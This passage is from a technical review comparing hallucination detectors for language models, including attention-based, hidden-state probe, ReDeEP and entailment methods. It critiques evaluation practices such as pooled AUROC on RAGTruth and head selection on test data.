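The next table gives the average AUROC for each model. The hidden states come from layer L−8, the strongest of the three layers on most cross-task tests. AggTruth uses Sum for Llama 2 and Gemma 2, and JS-Div for the others.

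| Model | Same task, hidden state | Same task, AggTruth | Cross-task, hidden state | Cross-task, AggTruth with all heads | Cross-task, AggTruth with selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.709 | 0.715 | 0.647 | 0.665 | 0.691 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.779 | 0.780 | 0.714 | 0.757 | 0.758 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.686 | 0.708 | 0.604 | 0.656 | 0.665 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.697 | 0.680 | 0.609 | 0.624 | 0.652 |
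| Average | 0.718 | 0.720 | 0.644 | 0.675 | 0.691 |

When detectors are trained and tested on the same task, attention and hidden states perform equally well on average. But in all four models, the best hidden-state layer beats AggTruth on question answering and loses to it on summaries. When detectors are tested on a different task from the one they were trained on, AggTruth leads by about 0.05.

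Part of that lead arises because Matys and colleagues reported, for each model and training task, the head selector that did best on the test sets. With all heads, Sum's score for Llama 2 on XSum falls from 0.670 to 0.582, below every hidden-state probe. Averaged over all the cross-task tests, selection accounts for about a third of the lead. AggTruth also offered four formulas to choose from, while the hidden-state baseline offered three layers and no feature selection.

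Those layers may not have been the best ones either, and earlier layers might have transferred better. L−8, the earliest of the three, gave the best hidden-state score in 13 of the 16 cross-task tests. The drop in later layers was steepest in Gemma 2 9B, where probes trained on summaries scored 0.604, 0.443 and 0.316 on HotPotQA at layers 34, 38 and 42, the last two below chance. A gain from layers before L−8 is more plausible for Gemma than for Llama 2, because Chuang and colleagues had tried layer 20 of Llama 2 7B and found no gain.

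### The original data with a clean split

Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, went back to the responses that Chuang and colleagues had published. They report that the original random split could put passages from one response in both the training and test data, which supports the suspicion that overlap had inflated the within-task window scores. Their own split keeps each response whole. They also scored single tokens instead of windows, with these AUROC results:

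| Detector | Within NQ | Within CNN/DM | NQ to CNN/DM | CNN/DM to NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, layer 24 | **0.730** | 0.713 | 0.634 | **0.638** |
| Lookback Lens, original regularisation | 0.708 | 0.719 | – | – |
| Lookback Lens, tuned regularisation | 0.719 | **0.744** | **0.686** | 0.620 |

The hidden-state probe no longer has the within-task lead of about 0.10 that it had on windows. Hidden states do slightly better on answers and attention ratios do slightly better on summaries, the same split that Matys and colleagues found. Attention ratios again transfer better from answers to summaries than in the other direction.

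Frasca and colleagues also built a much richer detector, a neural network that takes the attention weights between individual pairs of tokens as input. It scored 0.748 on NQ and 0.754 on CNN/DM, only 0.01 to 0.03 above tuned Lookback Lens. Adding the layer-24 hidden states to the input lowered its scores to 0.722 and 0.709.

### A linear probe on an observer model

O'Neill and colleagues wanted a detector that works without access to the model that wrote the text. They join the source and the continuation into one document and run a separate, frozen "observer" model over it, Gemma 2 9B in most experiments. They then apply a logistic regression to the observer's hidden state at the full stop that ends the last sentence, by which point the observer has processed the source and the whole sentence. They call this hidden state the residual stream, a common name for the running total that each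 layer adds to.

The news data consist of 1,000 examples each from CNN/DM and XSum. GPT-4.1-mini replaced one sentence of a summary with either a faithful sentence or one containing an invented detail. The third dataset, ContraTales, has 2,000 examples of short stories written by language models. Each story opens with a fact, continues for several sentences without mentioning it again, and ends in a way that fits or contradicts it. In one story, Jack has been bald for ten years. He goes to the barber for scalp oil in the correct ending and for a haircut in the contradictory one.

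They adapted Lookback Lens to this design by taking the ratios from the observer's attention and averaging them over the last sentence. For Gemma 2 9B, this gives 672 ratios, compared with 3,584 numbers in a hidden state. The other baselines measure word overlap with the source, the share of names that are new, and similarity in meaning.

The results are F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged sentences that are errors, with recall, the share of errors that the detector flags:

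F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The probe scored 0.99 on CNN/DM and 0.97 on XSum, 5 to 8 points ahead of Lookback Lens, the closest baseline. On ContraTales, the probe scored 0.75, word overlap 0.66, new names 0.55 and Lookback Lens 0.48. The reported lead of 5 to 27 points therefore combines a narrow win over a strong Lookback Lens on news with a wide win on ContraTales, where Lookback Lens failed. The often-quoted 0.84 on ContraTales comes from a larger observer, Gemma 2 27B, and is not part of the comparison with Lookback Lens.

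The ContraTales scores look less impressive when compared with trivial strategies. If half the endings are contradictions, as the paired design implies, flagging every ending gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Word overlap does no better, and Lookback Lens does about as well as flagging endings by coin toss. The probe beats flagging every ending by 8 points.

Further training on 1,000 correct ContraTales endings, without any error labels, raised the 9B observer's F1 from 0.75 to 0.89. O'Neill and colleagues describe the test examples as unseen. But if only the probe had not seen them, the observer may have been trained on some of the correct endings in the test set, which would make those easier to tell from the incorrect ones.

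The probe also lost little accuracy when trained on one news dataset and tested on the other, while word overlap fell from 0.78 to 0.42. This transfer is much easier than the one from answers to summaries, because the same model wrote the errors in both news datasets from the same instructions.

### Why the rankings differ

| Design choice | AggTruth | Observer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text | The four models under test | GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini |
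| Errors | Arose naturally; GPT-4o marked them | Written on request |
| Text scored | Eight-token windows | The last sentence |
| Training data | 1,535 answers or 1,000 summaries, cut into windows | About 800 news examples or 1,600 stories |
| Hidden state | Last layer, L−4 or L−8, averaged over the window | Layer chosen by validation, read at the final full stop |
| Source of attention weights | The model that wrote the text | The observer |
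| Metric | AUROC | F1 |

Training size is unlikely to explain the difference, since both studies used one to two thousand documents. The metric could matter more, because F1, unlike AUROC, depends on the detector's cut-off. In Frasca and colleagues' results on CNN/DM, changing the metric changes which detector leads. Tuned Lookback Lens beats the layer-24 probe on AUROC, 0.744 to 0.713, but the probe leads by 0.203 to 0.197 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which puts more emphasis on avoiding false alarms when errors are rare. That second gap is tiny, though, and a change of metric alone is unlikely to explain a 27-point difference.

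The length of the text scored also affects the ranking. In the original Lookback Lens experiments on transfer, hidden states and attention ratios tied when scoring marked spans, but attention ratios did better with eight-token windows. Scoring a whole sentence may therefore have helped the observer probe. The probe also uses a hidden state from after the complete claim, while a window can end before the word that makes the claim false.

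*FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) compares attention features with hidden states, taking both from an observer model that did not write the answers. The observers were Qwen3 models in four sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They read finished answers from HaluBench, TRIVIA+ and the question-answering part of RAGTruth, whose errors arose naturally and were marked by people. The researchers recorded the hidden states of a middle layer and how much weight each attention head placed on its most-attended tokens, and condensed each set of features to 64 numbers. They then trained a logistic regression with tuned regularisation on each set, which makes this the most evenly matched of the comparisons here. The table gives F1, averaged over the four observer sizes.

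| Input to the classifier | RAGTruth QA | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states (64 numbers) | 0.560 | 0.729 | 0.642 |
| Attention, every head (64 numbers) | **0.586** | 0.746 | 0.634 |
| Attention, averaged over 1 to 32 heads (7 numbers) | 0.548 | 0.631 | 0.532 |
| Hidden states and every-head attention (128 numbers) | 0.573 | **0.759** | **0.655** |

When every head is included, an observer's attention does about as well as its hidden states. The small differences could easily be due to chance, since the RAGTruth test has only 150 questions. The seven-number summary scores about 0.10 lower than hidden states on two datasets, so the way a detector condenses attention again matters a lot. Earlier work also found that Qwen3-14B's lookback ratios could detect errors in other models' text, so switching to an observer does not by itself explain why Lookback Lens failed on ContraTales.

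Matys and colleagues had warned that AggTruth cannot run with FlashAttention, a fast way of computing attention that never stores the full table of weights. Volodichev and colleagues' software removes this limitation by calculating the summary numbers during or just after the attention computation. For Qwen3-8B, this adds 16% to the time for a 2,000-token input and 1.4% for a 35,000-token input.

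The kind of error better explains the ContraTales result. A low lookback ratio is plausible for an invented detail in a news summary. But an observer model reading about Jack's haircut may attend strongly to the sentence saying he is bald, because the two conflict. The ratio may not reflect this, because it compares the whole story with an ending of only about a dozen tokens and averages in the harmless words before "haircut".

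An appendix to the paper by O'Neill and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 35 features from Gemma 2 27B. On ContraTales, one of the most useful features was the ending's maximum attention to any part of the story. Attention weights seem to contain evidence of these contradictions, but the lookback ratio loses it by averaging.

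Errors written on request may also have made the probe look better than it is. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that such text can contain patterns that natural errors lack. The effect can be large. On HaluEval, which Chuang and colleagues had avoided for a similar reason, Volodichev and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.970 using only the number of words in an answer. ContraTales pairs endings of similar structure, but in three of its four published examples, the correct ending has someone avoid the obvious action. Sarah refuses a peanut butter sandwich, Daniel watches the swimmers from a bench, and Laura looks up a restaurant in a directory instead of sending a text. A probe could learn to favour such endings without using the story. All of the paper's text-only baselines compare the ending with its source, so none of them would reveal this shortcut. Testing the probe on the endings alone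 would reveal it. Running the probe and AggTruth on natural errors, with the same observer and the same sentences, would show whether the probe still does better.

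## ReDeEP on RAGTruth: how task type inflated a detector's score

Shortcuts can also turn up in datasets of natural errors, such as RAGTruth. ReDeEP, a detector based on a detailed theory of how transformers make contextual errors, did well on this dataset. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that a rule based only on task type scores almost as high. With Llama 2 7B, logistic regression on hidden states beat ReDeEP on RAGTruth, but both fell to about chance on a new dataset.

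### How ReDeEP works

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) proposes two causes of contextual hallucinations: the model uses the document too little, and it relies too much on what it learned in training. ReDeEP computes a score for each cause and combines them.

The context score uses copying heads, which are attention heads that tend to make the words they attend to more likely to appear next. For each response token, ReDeEP finds the 10% of document tokens on which a copying head puts the most weight. It averages the last-layer hidden states of those tokens into one vector, *e*, and compares it with the current token's last-layer hidden state, *x*:

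context score = e · x / (|e| |x|).

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The context score reflects how closely the new text resembles whatever the head attended to, so a head could put just 5% of its weight on the document and still score high. The lookback ratio, by contrast, measures only how much attention the prompt gets.

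The knowledge score uses the feedforward networks, which earlier research describes as a store of facts from training. A model normally converts only its final hidden state into probabilities for the next token, but a technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion at earlier points. ReDeEP does this just before and just after a feedforward network makes its addition. If the two sets of probabilities are *p* and *q*, then

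knowledge score = ½ Σ p_i log₂(p_i / m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log₂(q_i / m_i), with m_i = (p_i + q_i) / 2.

This quantity, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 if the network changes nothing and 1 if *p* and *q* have no words in common. For example, if the model gives "Paris" and "Lyon" 50% each before the addition and 90% and 10% after it, the divergence is about 0.15.

The error score for a token is then

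error score = α × (sum of knowledge scores) − β × (sum of context scores),

and the score for a response is the average over its tokens. Sun and colleagues used validation data to choose β and the number of heads and layers. For Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth, they settled on one copying head, ten feedforward layers, α = 1 and β = 0.2. The final step is therefore a weighted sum of 11 numbers, far fewer than the 4,096 that a linear probe reads. ReDeEP is the more complicated detector only because of the theory and computation behind those 11 numbers. A second version works on chunks of text instead of tokens and uses a separate embedding model to compare them.

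To support the theory, Sun and colleagues showed that 1,006 of Llama 2 7B's 1,024 heads had a higher average context score in correct responses than in erroneous ones. In 77.5% of cases, GPT-4o also judged that the passage the model attended to most while writing an error was the one that exposed the error. They conclude that the model usually attends to the right passage but loses the information later, which would limit any detector that measures only where attention goes.

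On RAGTruth as a whole, the token version of ReDeEP reached an AUROC of 0.733 with Llama 2 7B, and the chunk version reached 0.746. The best other method, RAGAS, scored 0.729. It uses GPT-4o-mini to check each claim against the document. SAPLMA scored 0.704.

### Three tasks with different error rates

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gave the same 2,965 prompts to six models. Depending on the prompt, the model had to answer an everyday question using three web passages, summarize a news article, or describe a restaurant or bar from customer reviews and a structured data record in JSON. In one example of this last task, called data-to-text, the record lists WiFi as "no", but Llama 2 7B wrote that the restaurant had free WiFi. Annotators also counted it as an error when a model treated a blank field as a "no".

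Partly because of such fields, 69% of data-to-text responses contain an error, compared with 29% of answers and 30% of summaries. On the test set's 150 prompts for each task, Llama 2 7B made errors in 123 data-to-text descriptions, 52 answers and 51 summaries.

This matters because a pooled AUROC, calculated over all tasks together, compares every error with every correct response, including those from other tasks. Suppose tasks A and B have 100 responses each, with errors in 90% of A and 20% of B. A detector that recognises the task and nothing else gives every response in A a high score and every response in B a low one. Within each task all its scores are tied, so its AUROC is 0.5. The pooled calculation looks different:

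| Error from | Correct response from | Number of pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 90 × 80 = 7,200 | 1 |
| A | A | 90 × 10 = 900 | 0.5 |
| B | B | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | 0.5 |
| B | A | 20 × 10 = 200 | 0 |

The total credit is 7,200 + 450 + 800 = 8,450 out of 9,900 pairs, so the pooled AUROC is 0.85. That is higher than ReDeEP's score on RAGTruth, even though this detector doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either task.

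### ReDeEP's score within each task

Dubanowska and colleagues applied this idea to RAGTruth with a rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else. They also calculated the AUROC of ReDeEP's token version separately for each task and trained several other classifiers on Llama 2 7B's internals.

| Detector | Pooled | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
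| Flag all data-to-text | 0.712 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| ReDeEP, token version | 0.732 | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 |
| Logistic regression | **0.795** | 0.690 | **0.656** | 0.638 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.682 | 0.523 | **0.641** |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.711 | **0.711** | 0.639 | 0.618 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 |

ReDeEP's pooled score is higher than any of its three scores within a task, but only 0.02 above the rule's. The error counts show that about 73% of the pairs in the pooled AUROC match an error from one task with a correct response from another. The published scores imply that ReDeEP ranks about 80% of these pairs correctly, while the rule scores 79%. For pairs within a single task, the figures are 55% and 50%. Nearly all of ReDeEP's advantage over chance therefore comes from comparisons between tasks, where a rule that doesn't use the response does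 about as well.

Chance could explain why the 0.395 on data-to-text is worse than guessing. Only 27 of those 150 responses are correct, and with so few, a detector with no signal could easily score anywhere from 0.38 to 0.62. The 0.636 on question answering is unlikely to be due to chance, so ReDeEP seems to detect some errors there.

The pattern also holds for a larger model and a newer one. On Llama 2 13B, the rule scores 0.809 and ReDeEP's token version scores 0.818, but the token version scores only 0.534 to 0.668 within individual tasks. On Llama 3 8B, ReDeEP scores 0.753 with tasks pooled and at most 0.597 on any one task. Dubanowska and colleagues split only the token version by task, so the chunk version may do better within tasks than these figures suggest.

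The split doesn't show how information about the task gets into ReDeEP's score. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression to recognise JSON prompts from Llama 2 7B's last hidden state, and it made no mistakes on the test set. That explains how a hidden-state probe could use the shortcut, but ReDeEP uses only 11 computed scores. Task information may get in because a restaurant description resembles its JSON record less than a summary resembles its article, which would lower the context score for the whole task. If so, the finding about the 1,006 heads has the same weakness, because Sun and colleagues compared correct and erroneous responses from all three tasks together.

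The knowledge score could also differ between tasks. Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) designed a related measure in *LUMINA* of how much a model relies on its own knowledge, based on how late in the model's layers a prediction settles. The measure was higher for data-to-text than for summaries in all four models they tested. They count this as evidence that it works, since they expect writing from a data record to require more knowledge. They may be right, but in a pooled test on RAGTruth the same difference raises the AUROC even if the measure can't tell errors from correct text within a task.

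Datasets with only question answering avoid this shortcut. On one of them, HalluRAG, Yeh and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.677 for ReDeEP with Llama 2 7B and 0.765 to 0.787 with two other models. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) ran the official code for the chunk version. With Llama 2 7B, it scored 0.747 on RAGTruth but 0.593 on their own dataset, TRIVIA+. The TRIVIA+ test was harder in other ways, because Llama models wrote none of the responses and the 14% that were too long for the GPU's memory got a default score. ReDeEP seems to have some real ability to detect errors in answers, but that ability varies a lot between datasets and models.

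### Whether logistic regression really did better

The probe in the table is a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of the response. Its pooled score of 0.795 is also inflated by task type, since it is well above the probe's score on each of the three tasks. Within each task, the probe still scores higher than ReDeEP, by 0.05 to 0.26.

The choice of layer may have given the probe an advantage over ReDeEP. Dubanowska and colleagues trained two probes per layer, one on the hidden state before the attention step and one on the hidden state before the feedforward step, which makes 64 probes for Llama 2 7B. They report layer 15 as the "best result" and don't mention using validation data to choose it. If they chose it on the test set, the probe's scores are somewhat too high. ReDeEP had validation data for its settings.

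The probe did worse in another experiment in the same paper. The researchers trained a logistic regression on one RAGTruth task at a time, using the layer that had done best overall. When they tested it on the task it was trained on, it scored 0.556 on data-to-text, 0.601 on summaries and 0.572 on answers, where ReDeEP scored 0.636. The paper does not explain why the probe's scores are lower here than in the main comparison. One possibility is that the probe in the main comparison had more training data because it was trained on all three tasks.

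The AUROC comparison probably puts the probe at a disadvantage. AUROC should be calculated from a detector's full range of scores, but Dubanowska and colleagues seem to have used yes-or-no verdicts for several classifiers. The sparse-autoencoder classifier's reported precision of 0.666 and recall of 0.854 give exactly its AUROC of 0.711 if every response gets only a yes or a no. For logistic regression, the AUROC equals the reported recall on two of the three tasks, as it would with yes-or-no verdicts if that recall is an average over errors and correct responses. Reducing probabilities to verdicts discards most of the ranking and usually lowers the AUROC. ReDeEP's AUROC does not show this pattern.

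These problems bias the results in different directions, and the test sets are small. The results suggest that a linear probe does about as well as ReDeEP within a task, and perhaps better, but they are too weak to show how much better.

More complicated classifiers trained on the same internals did not do consistently better. The random forest roughly matched logistic regression on answers and summaries but was close to chance on data-to-text. The sparse-autoencoder classifier uses features from a separate network, which turns each hidden state into a long list of numbers that are mostly zero. Researchers hope that each number stands for a recognisable concept. This classifier did slightly better than logistic regression on answers and slightly worse on the other two tasks, even though Dubanowska and colleagues report a different layer and way of summarising the features for each task. *Toward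 Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead reports that such features detect unsupported output better than existing methods. It selects the features that carry the most information about the labels and uses them in a more flexible classifier, which might explain the difference.

The ranking changes for Llama 3 8B, where the pooled AUROC is 0.822 for the random forest, 0.753 for ReDeEP and 0.700 for logistic regression. But all four of the logistic regression's pooled results match its results on a different dataset, SQuAD, to within 0.0001, and the random forest's results on summaries are identical to those for Llama 2 7B. These matches are probably copying errors, so we can't tell from the Llama 3 comparison which detector is better.

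### Transfer to SQuAD

SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Dubanowska and colleagues had each model answer the questions from the passages, then used Llama 3 70B to judge the answers against reference answers written by people. All the scores below are AUROC on SQuAD with Llama 2 7B.

| Detector | Trained or tuned on RAGTruth | SQuAD evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.516 | 0.516 |
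| Logistic regression | 0.514 | **0.686** |
| Random forest | 0.503 | 0.658 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.485 | 0.668 |
| SAPLMA | **0.552** | – |

ReDeEP and logistic regression score almost the same after transfer only because neither works. In the right-hand column, logistic regression trained on SQuAD reaches 0.686, so Llama 2 7B's hidden states contain some information about these errors, and a few labels from the new dataset might be enough to use it. ReDeEP's AUROC, by contrast, is the same in both columns, although its precision and recall differ, which suggests that the researchers adjusted only its cut-off.

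ReDeEP's settings also transferred poorly between RAGTruth and Dolly, the other dataset that Sun and colleagues used. For Llama 3 8B, they had chosen three copying heads and 30 of the 32 feedforward layers on RAGTruth, but one head and one layer on Dolly. When Dubanowska and colleagues ran ReDeEP on Dolly with the RAGTruth settings, its AUROC fell from 0.622 to 0.501. On RAGTruth with the Dolly settings, it fell only from 0.754 to 0.723, but that is a pooled score, and task type may have kept it high. ReDeEP doesn't train a classifier on labelled errors in the usual way, but it needs labelled data from the right source to choose its heads and layers.

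The paper's conclusion that every detector performs "no better than random" on new data is too strong for logistic regression. If its AUROC was calculated from yes-or-no predictions, a threshold that doesn't suit the new dataset alone can push it to 0.5, however well the probe ranks the answers. Two results suggest this happened. With Llama 3 8B, a probe trained on summaries flagged essentially none of the errors in SQuAD. In the reverse test, the sparse-autoencoder classifier trained on SQuAD flagged every response in RAGTruth. Both sets of predictions would give an AUROC of about 0.5, even if the underlying scores contained useful information.

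Earlier results also suggest that hidden-state probes can do better than the 0.515 that logistic regression averages over the six possible transfers between RAGTruth's tasks. The probes of Matys and colleagues averaged 0.644 when transferred between question answering and summaries. But the cut-off can't fully explain the low scores, because ReDeEP's 0.516 and SAPLMA's 0.552 appear to come from full scores and are not much better.

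### Rules for testing a detector

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend starting from a precise definition of a hallucination and then comparing any new detector with simple linear probes and with naive rules based on dataset features such as task type. Researchers should train or tune the detector on one dataset and test it on another, even if it has no trained classifier, because settings such as ReDeEP's choice of heads can also fit one dataset too closely. They should also check that the detector is logically consistent, so that it doesn't count both a statement and its negation as true, and have it mark the incorrect part of a response. Dubanowska and colleagues knew of no detector based purely on activations that anyone had evaluated this way, although CH-Wang and colleagues had scored individual tokens with hidden-state probes in 2023.

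Comparing a detector with naive rules is the easiest of these checks, and it applies to more than task type. In RAGTruth, 14% of GPT-4's responses contain an error, compared with 66% of Mistral 7B's, so a detector tested on pooled responses from several models can raise its score by recognising which model wrote each one. Response length may also inflate scores. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that simple rules based on length can rival complex detectors, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu later included a text-only control in their comparison of twenty-two detectors.

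Scoring a detector separately on each task and averaging the results gives a better summary than a pooled score, because the detector gets no credit for recognising the task. Pooled scores have some use, since a service with the same mix of tasks as RAGTruth would catch many errors by sending most data-to-text responses for review. But the service already knows which task it has set the model, so it doesn't need a detector to identify the task.

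Sun and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Later papers differ in whether they report results by task. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports RAGTruth results for each task along with their average. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) still uses ReDeEP's pooled scores of 0.733 and 0.746 as its baseline and reports gains of 6.5 to 10.3 points over them. Without scores for each task, a gain of that size could come from finding more errors or from recognising the task more reliably.

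## Grounding Probes: a linear probe against entailment, span and prompted checkers

The observer probe of O'Neill and colleagues did well on errors that language models had written on request. In October 2026, Rathmayr and colleagues tested the same kind of probe on RAGTruth, where the errors arose naturally and people marked them. They compared it with an entailment model, a model trained to mark unsupported words, and the observer itself, prompted to say whether the response was supported. The probe had the highest AUROC. Much of its lead probably comes from training on 15,090 labelled RAGTruth responses, which the entailment model and the prompted observer were not trained on. The model that marks unsupported words was trained on the same responses. Its AUROC was only 0.030 lower than the probe's, and its F1 was higher.

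In July 2025, O'Neill and colleagues published work that probes a model other than the one that wrote the response. Rathmayr and colleagues, whose paper came later, write that they know of no earlier work that does this. Yeh and colleagues had also used one model to score another's responses, though without training a probe. The main additions in Rathmayr and colleagues' paper are the human-marked errors, stronger competitors and a careful study of overfitting.

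### From hidden states to one weighted sum

The observer is Qwen2.5, with 3, 7 or 14 billion parameters, or Llama 3.1 8B. It processes the supplied passages, the question and the finished response in one pass and generates no text. Rathmayr and colleagues average the hidden states from a middle layer over the response's tokens, which worked better than using the final layer or single tokens. They exclude the passages' tokens, whose hidden states don't depend on the response that follows because these models process text from left to right.

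The average, *h*, then goes through three steps:

z = (h − μ) / σ

x = Wᵀz

P(error) = sigmoid(w · x + b)

The first step standardises each number in *h*, using its mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training responses. The second step projects the standardised vector onto the top 512 principal components, which are the directions along which the standardised training vectors vary most and form the columns of *W*. Logistic regression then takes a weighted sum of the resulting 512 numbers.

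All three steps are linear up to the sigmoid, so they collapse into one. Substituting the first two lines into the third gives

P(error) = sigmoid(w̃ · h + b̃), with w̃ = (Ww) / σ and b̃ = b − w̃ · μ,

where the division by σ goes number by number. As a toy case, take a hidden state of two numbers, (3, 10), with means (1, 2) and standard deviations (2, 4). Standardising gives (1, 2). Projecting onto the single direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. With a weight of 0.5 and *b* = −0.6, the result is 0.5. The shortcut has weights (0.15, 0.1) and b̃ = −0.95, and 0.45 + 1 − 0.95 is also 0.5.

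The finished detector is therefore an ordinary linear probe, and the projection adds no computation when the detector runs. The projection matters only during training, when logistic regression fits 513 values instead of the 2,049 to 5,121 that the full hidden states would need.

### The checkers it competed with

The entailment model is MiniCheck, which Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) built to check one sentence at a time against a document. The version in this comparison has 770 million parameters and was trained on 35,000 examples, none of them from RAGTruth. GPT-4 helped to make 14,000 of these. For one type of example, it took each fact in a claim and wrote two sentences that supported the fact only when combined, then put them in a document. Leaving out one of the sentences produced a document that no longer supported the claim. The other 21,000 examples came from ANLI, an existing entailment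 dataset. Across ten fact-checking datasets, MiniCheck averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims). GPT-4 averaged 75.3% and cost more than 400 times as much.

The second rival, *LettuceDetect* (2025), is by Kovács and Recski, who also wrote Grounding Probes with Rathmayr. It is a text encoder with 150 million parameters in its base size and 396 million in its large one, trained on RAGTruth to label each token of a response as supported or not. In one RAGTruth example, the passage explains that the third quartile splits off the lowest 75% of the data, or the highest 25%, but the response has "highest 75%". LettuceDetect should mark those two words. Rathmayr and colleagues used the highest token score as the score for the whole response.

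For the third comparison, Grounding Probes asked each observer whether any part of the response was unsupported by the context, and used the probability of "Yes" as the error score. This method uses the same model and text as the probe, and both need one pass through the model.

### Results on 2,700 responses

The RAGTruth test set has 900 responses for each of its three tasks, and 34.9% of all the responses contain an error. F1 in this table uses a cut-off of 0.5. The last column is the average time per response.

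| Detector | AUROC | F1 | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.663 | 0.577 | 131 (older GPU) |
| Qwen2.5 3B, asked directly | 0.661 | 0.239 | 41 (separate machine) |
| LettuceDetect-base | 0.840 | 0.751 | 53 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.864 | **0.792** | 81 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 | 0.738 | 60 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 7B | 0.884 | 0.752 | 119 |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.888 | 0.755 | 120 |
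| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | **0.894** | 0.763 | 198 |

Asking the four observers directly gave AUROCs from 0.418 to 0.728. Each probe outscored the same model's direct answer by at least 0.166, the gap for Qwen2.5 14B. The probes also scored far above the near-chance RAGTruth results that Hussain and Kantarcioglu report for other detectors.

Flagging every response would give an F1 of 0.52. MiniCheck scores barely above that, and the prompted 3B model scores well below it, apparently because it almost never answered "Yes". Ranking the responses by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.664, level with both MiniCheck and the 3B model.

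LettuceDetect-large has a higher F1 than any probe, and the choice of cut-off doesn't explain this. Rathmayr and colleagues report that each probe's F1 at 0.5 is within 0.006 of the best any cut-off could give on this test set. The best probe therefore can't reach 0.77, while LettuceDetect-large scores 0.792 without tuning. AUROC averages over every cut-off, so the probe's advantage in AUROC must come from cut-offs that give a lower F1, such as very strict or very lenient ones. LettuceDetect-large would be the better choice for flagging responses with a good balance of precision and recall. It is also more than twice as fast as the 14B probe and marks the unsupported words.

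Pooling the three tasks inflates these scores, as it inflated ReDeEP's. The next table reports each task separately, using the 14B observer for the probe.

| Detector | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summaries | Average of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.855 | **0.897** | 0.746 | 0.833 |
| Probe | **0.858** | 0.880 | **0.838** | **0.859** |
| Response length alone | 0.712 | 0.482 | 0.515 | 0.570 |

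The probe's lead over LettuceDetect comes almost entirely from summaries. The two tie on answers, and LettuceDetect is slightly ahead on data-to-text, where checking a description against a data record is closer to word-by-word matching. MiniCheck scores between 0.490 and 0.605 on the three tasks, and on answers it does worse than response length alone. Length accounts for little of the probe's performance. When Rathmayr and colleagues compared only responses of similar length, the probe's pooled AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881.

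### How much of the lead comes from the labels

MiniCheck had two disadvantages. It was not trained on RAGTruth's labels, and it apparently had to score whole responses, although the claims in its synthetic training data average 12 to 19 words. Rathmayr and colleagues describe giving it the same context, question and response as the probe, and don't mention splitting the response into sentences. MiniCheck's developers explain on LLM-AggreFact's page, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, that such a checker has to run many times to find the errors in a response with many sentences. A fairer test would score each sentence and use the worst score for the whole response. This would probably raise MiniCheck's AUROC but multiply its running time.

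The prompted observers had no labels either. Rathmayr and colleagues wrote a single prompt template, did not tune it for any model, and call the results a lower bound on what prompting could achieve. The prompt worked so badly for Llama 3.1 8B that reversing the model's scores would have raised its result from 0.418 to 0.582. Even so, Grounding Probes concludes that "the hidden state carries what the decoded verdict does not."

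This conclusion mixes up two differences between the probe and a prompted model. The probe reads the hidden state instead of the answer, and it has also learned from thousands of examples what RAGTruth's annotators count as an error. Some of their rules, such as the one about blank fields in a restaurant's record, are hard to guess, and a prompted model has to apply its own standard.

The choice of labels also seems to matter a great deal. Rathmayr and colleagues trained other probes on the same observers, using up to 428,619 question-answering examples that had no supplied document and were labelled by whether the answer was correct. On RAGTruth, these probes scored 0.642 to 0.723, about the same as MiniCheck and the prompted Qwen models. The comparison isn't clean, because these probes also used the full hidden states, other layers and compressed model weights, but reading hidden states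 was clearly not enough without suitable labels.

The second result concerns models that give their verdict as text. Kovács and Recski list an F1 of 0.634 for GPT-4-turbo when asked to find errors in RAGTruth, and 0.787 for Llama 2 13B, a weaker model, after training on RAGTruth's labels. GPT-4-turbo flagged about 73% of all responses, including every data-to-text description. The trained Llama 2 13B also had a higher F1 than the best probe, which scored 0.763. Rathmayr and colleagues did not run a labelled comparison between a probe and a trained written verdict from the same observer, which would show how much the hidden state itself adds.

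LettuceDetect is therefore the better comparison, since it learned from the same training responses. The probe's 0.030 lead in AUROC has a 95% interval of 0.015 to 0.045, so it is unlikely to be chance, but the two detectors differ in more than their use of hidden states or text. LettuceDetect trained on labels that marked which words were wrong, while the probe had only one yes-or-no label per response. The probe had the advantage of training on the exact task it was tested on, and its observer has about 35 times as many parameters as LettuceDetect-large. With the 3B observer, which is still eight times larger, the lead shrinks to 0.015.

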